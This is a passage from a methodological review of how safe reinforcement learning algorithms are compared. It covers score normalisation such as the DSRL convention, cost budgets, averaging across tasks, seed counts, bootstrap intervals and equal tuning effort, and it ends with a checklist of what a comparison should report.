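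They acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation. Rescaling also makes the result depend on algorithms that have no chance of winning. The worst of the eight, DDPG-Lagrangian, had a cost of 11,676. If its cost had been ten times as high, the rescaled violations of the other algorithms would have shrunk, and the two versions of SAC would have led for every weight above about 0.13. Discarding algorithms over the budget before the sweep would prevent both problems.

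It would also leave some environments without a winner. TRPO-Lagrangian was named best in two chemical scheduling problems with a cost of 71, nearly three times the budget, because no algorithm came closer to meeting it. It is more useful for a plant manager to know that none of the algorithms is safe enough than to know which came closest.

Ranking algorithms by test results alone can miss harm done during training. In the benchmark's grid storage environment, SAC-Lagrangian was best, with a test cost of 0.03. But Ramanujam and colleagues flag a large gap between its training and test costs, and by their definition of a large gap, its average cost in the last round of training must have been above 100.

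In an inventory problem, all eight algorithms had zero cost, and the best of them, OnCRPO, earned a reward of 7,599. A traditional rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls below a threshold earned 10,949, and the best possible reward is 11,266. Comparing the algorithms only with one another would not have shown how far they all were from a good solution.

### The DSRL convention

Most recent papers on learning from recorded data use a convention from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, known as DSRL. It provides recorded episodes for 38 simulated tasks in three collections: Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. The normalised scores are

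$$\bar R = \frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}, \qquad \bar C = \frac{C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and ε is a small number that avoids division by zero when the budget is zero. Liu and colleagues multiply the return score by 100 in their formula, but their results use a scale from 0 to 1. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and the best policy is the safe one with the highest return.

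DSRL's convention has two advantages over dividing by PPO's results: the safety threshold is 1 on every task, and nobody has to train a reference algorithm. Its main limitation for work on exploration is that it scores only the final policy, since an agent that learns from recordings takes no actions during training. Evaluators who use the convention for an agent that explores also need a measure of harm during training, such as the cost rate.

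Papers apply the convention differently, so the same score can mean different things. *GAS* (2026) divides return by the maximum without subtracting the minimum. If recorded returns run from 200 to 400, a policy with a return of 300 scores 0.75 by that formula and 0.5 by DSRL's. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a formula that rescales cost between its minimum and maximum. If the budget is 10 and recorded costs run from 0 to 100, a policy with a cost of 30 scores 0.3, although its cost is three times the budget.

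### Changing the budget

The budgets also differ between papers. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget of 10 for Safety Gymnasium and 5 for the other two collections, while *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 10 for all three.

This difference can change which algorithm wins. On a task where a car has to drive fast within limits, Keswani and colleagues report a return of 0.99 and a normalised cost of 1.10 for CDT, an algorithm that imitates recorded episodes with a chosen return and cost. With their budget of 5, CDT is unsafe, and COptiDICE wins with a return of 0.92 and no cost. With a budget of 10, the same CDT policy would have a normalised cost of 0.55 and would win, though CDT might behave differently because it takes the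 budget as an input.

Liu and colleagues test whether each algorithm can adapt by running it with three budgets and averaging the scores, but the average can hide a failure to adapt. For example, a policy that ignores the budget and always makes 15 contacts has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 against budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, which is below the limit of 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest budget. *GAS* groups its budgets into tight ones, at 10% to 30% of the maximum cost, and loose ones, at 70% to 90%. Reporting the two groups separately would show how an algorithm performs under each.

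A single budget can also put algorithms that do not use one at an unfair disadvantage. *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) proposes a method that tries to avoid every violation, and it uses a budget of 10 only to report results. Under that budget, a cost of 0 counts as no better than a cost of 9, and the method may give up return that another algorithm can get by using the whole budget. The comparison is fair only if the designer regards a cost of 9 as harmless.

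### Averaging over tasks

Rescaling returns on a single task never changes their order, but when an evaluator averages over tasks, the reference values used for rescaling determine how much each task counts. Suppose algorithm A earns 4 on one task and 10 on another, while B earns 2 and 18. Dividing these returns by reference values of 10 and 20 gives averages of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. Lowering the first reference value to 4 changes the averages to 0.75 and 0.70, which puts A ahead.

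| Reference returns | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 20 | (2.0 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 | (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 |
| 8 and 20 | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | (0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575 |

A wins with the first set of reference returns and B with the second, although neither algorithm has changed. If the reference algorithm does poorly on a task, that task gets a large weight. Safety Gym's violation score has the same problem more severely. On a task with a budget of 25 contacts, an algorithm that averages 30 has a normalised violation of 2.5 if PPO averages 27, but 0.1 if PPO averages 75.

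Averaging costs causes a different problem, because a low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. In Liu and colleagues' results, CDT exceeds the cost budget on nine of 15 Safety Gymnasium tasks and only one of five Bullet Safety Gym tasks, yet its average normalised cost is slightly lower on Safety Gymnasium (1.01) than on Bullet Safety Gym (1.08).

One bad task can also make an algorithm look unsafe in general. BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that met the constraint, has an average cost of 1.2 across three driving tasks, but its costs on the individual tasks are 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25.

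In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) report the number of tasks on which each algorithm is safe, as well as averages across tasks. Their algorithm, DexDICE, learns from one set of safe demonstrations and another set of effective ones. They compare it with methods including FBC, which imitates the effective demonstrations that look safe, and DemoDICE-S, which tries to match both sets. On eight Bullet Safety Gym tasks, FBC's average cost is 0.98 and DemoDICE-S's is 1.02, so only FBC meets the safety limit on average. But DemoDICE-S is safe on five tasks, one more than FBC.

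DexDICE is the best safe method on 19 of the 38 tasks, compared with nine for DemoDICE-S, but it is safe on 31 tasks and DemoDICE-S on 32. A designer who can test DexDICE on each task first and reject it where it is unsafe should prefer it, because it usually earns more reward where it is safe. But safety gives a designer little reason to prefer it if they will use one algorithm on many tasks without checking each one.

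### How many runs are enough

Testing one trained policy for 100 episodes gives a good estimate of that policy's cost. It does not show what would happen if the algorithm were trained again from a different random seed, the number that sets the initial network weights and other random choices. Comparing algorithms therefore requires several training runs of each.

Results are commonly averaged over three training runs, and the average can hide a run that violates the constraint. Keswani and colleagues report that their algorithm, FOCAL, meets the constraint on every task. On one task where a car has to reach a goal, its normalised cost is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have produced a policy with a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, while the other two had almost none.

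The bootstrap is a simple way to express this uncertainty. The evaluator draws a new sample of runs from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and computes its average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of those averages form the interval. For example, if five runs have costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 48, their average of 23 is within a budget of 25, but the bootstrap interval runs from about 14 to 36. The algorithm may therefore exceed the budget on average.

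*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports its main results with 95% bootstrap intervals over five runs and gives return and cost in their original units. But it labels an algorithm as within budget whenever the average cost is within budget, regardless of the interval. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the interval to be within budget, and the five runs above would fail it.

A bootstrap cannot make up for too few runs. With three runs, 1 resample in 27 (3.7%) contains only the lowest run, and another 1 in 27 contains only the highest. Each share exceeds the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts from each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. That range misses the algorithm's true median a quarter of the time. With five runs, the range from lowest to highest misses it about 6% of the time.

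The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results, which keeps one lucky run from deciding a comparison. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports it for return alongside the ordinary mean. For cost, however, the runs it drops may be the ones that matter most. If eight runs have costs of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 60 and 90, the interquartile mean is 10.75, which is within a budget of 25, but the ordinary mean is 26.25, which exceeds it. An evaluator who uses the interquartile mean for return should report the ordinary mean and the worst run for cost.

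Small samples are an even greater problem on real machines. Seo and colleagues tested five methods on a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. DexDICE succeeded in all ten of its trials, and DemoDICE-U succeeded in eight of ten. If two failures fell at random among those 20 trials, both would belong to the same method 47% of the time, so the success rates do not show that either method is better. DexDICE also never came within an unsafe distance of an obstacle, while DemoDICE-U did in 0.69% of time steps. Unsafe distance is better evidence of a difference because it includes near misses as well as failures.

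Testing methods under the same conditions makes small differences easier to detect. Tayal and colleagues started every method from the same 500 states, so no method could benefit from easier starts. The evaluator can then compare two policies state by state instead of comparing their averages.

### Equal tuning effort

Most algorithms have settings that affect both return and harm, and the developers of a new algorithm usually spend more time tuning it than tuning the algorithms they compare it with. Trying more settings makes the best result look better, even if every setting is equally good and results vary only by luck. If those results follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 settings will on average look 1.9 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of two only 0.6. The evaluator can remove this advantage by training the chosen setting again with new seeds and reporting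 only the new runs.

A comparison can still underrate an algorithm if nobody tried the settings that suit it. Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that their results do not show the best that each could achieve. CPO's poor results on Safety Gym are therefore weaker evidence against it than they first appear. Ramanujam and colleagues note that CPO needs careful tuning to balance performance and feasibility.

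Recent papers control some of this. *Beyond Hard Constraints* gave every algorithm the same budgets and number of training updates, and reran some competing algorithms with their original code and settings. Seo and colleagues used one value of DexDICE's main caution setting on all 38 tasks. But algorithms trained equally may still be tuned unequally, and an algorithm's published settings may suit its original tasks better than new ones. The fairest approach is to fix the number of settings tried for each algorithm, choose among them by the same rule, and report the number.

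If tuning happens on a real machine, every trial run can do harm. An algorithm that makes 50 contacts in its final run, after 20 tuning runs with 200 contacts each, has made 4,050 in total. An algorithm that makes 300 contacts with its default settings is far safer to adopt. Tuning is less of a concern if the settings can come from a simulator, or if many later projects will reuse them.

### What a comparison should report

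Readers cannot check a ranking, or apply a different rule to the same results, without the following information.

1. **The budget and the ranking rule**, both chosen before the results were known, and what happens if no algorithm meets the budget.
2. **Return and cost on each task in their original units.** If there are normalised scores, include the formula and the reference values.
3. **Harm during training**, as total cost, cost rate and non-cancelling violation. Tuning runs count if they could do real harm.
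4. **The number of tasks and training runs that exceeded the budget**, and the cost of the worst run.
5. **The number of training runs and test episodes**, with an interval for both return and cost.
6. **The number of settings tried for each algorithm**, and how the final ones were chosen.
7. **Results for simple alternatives**: the same algorithm without a constraint, an agent that does nothing, and a traditional rule if the task has one.
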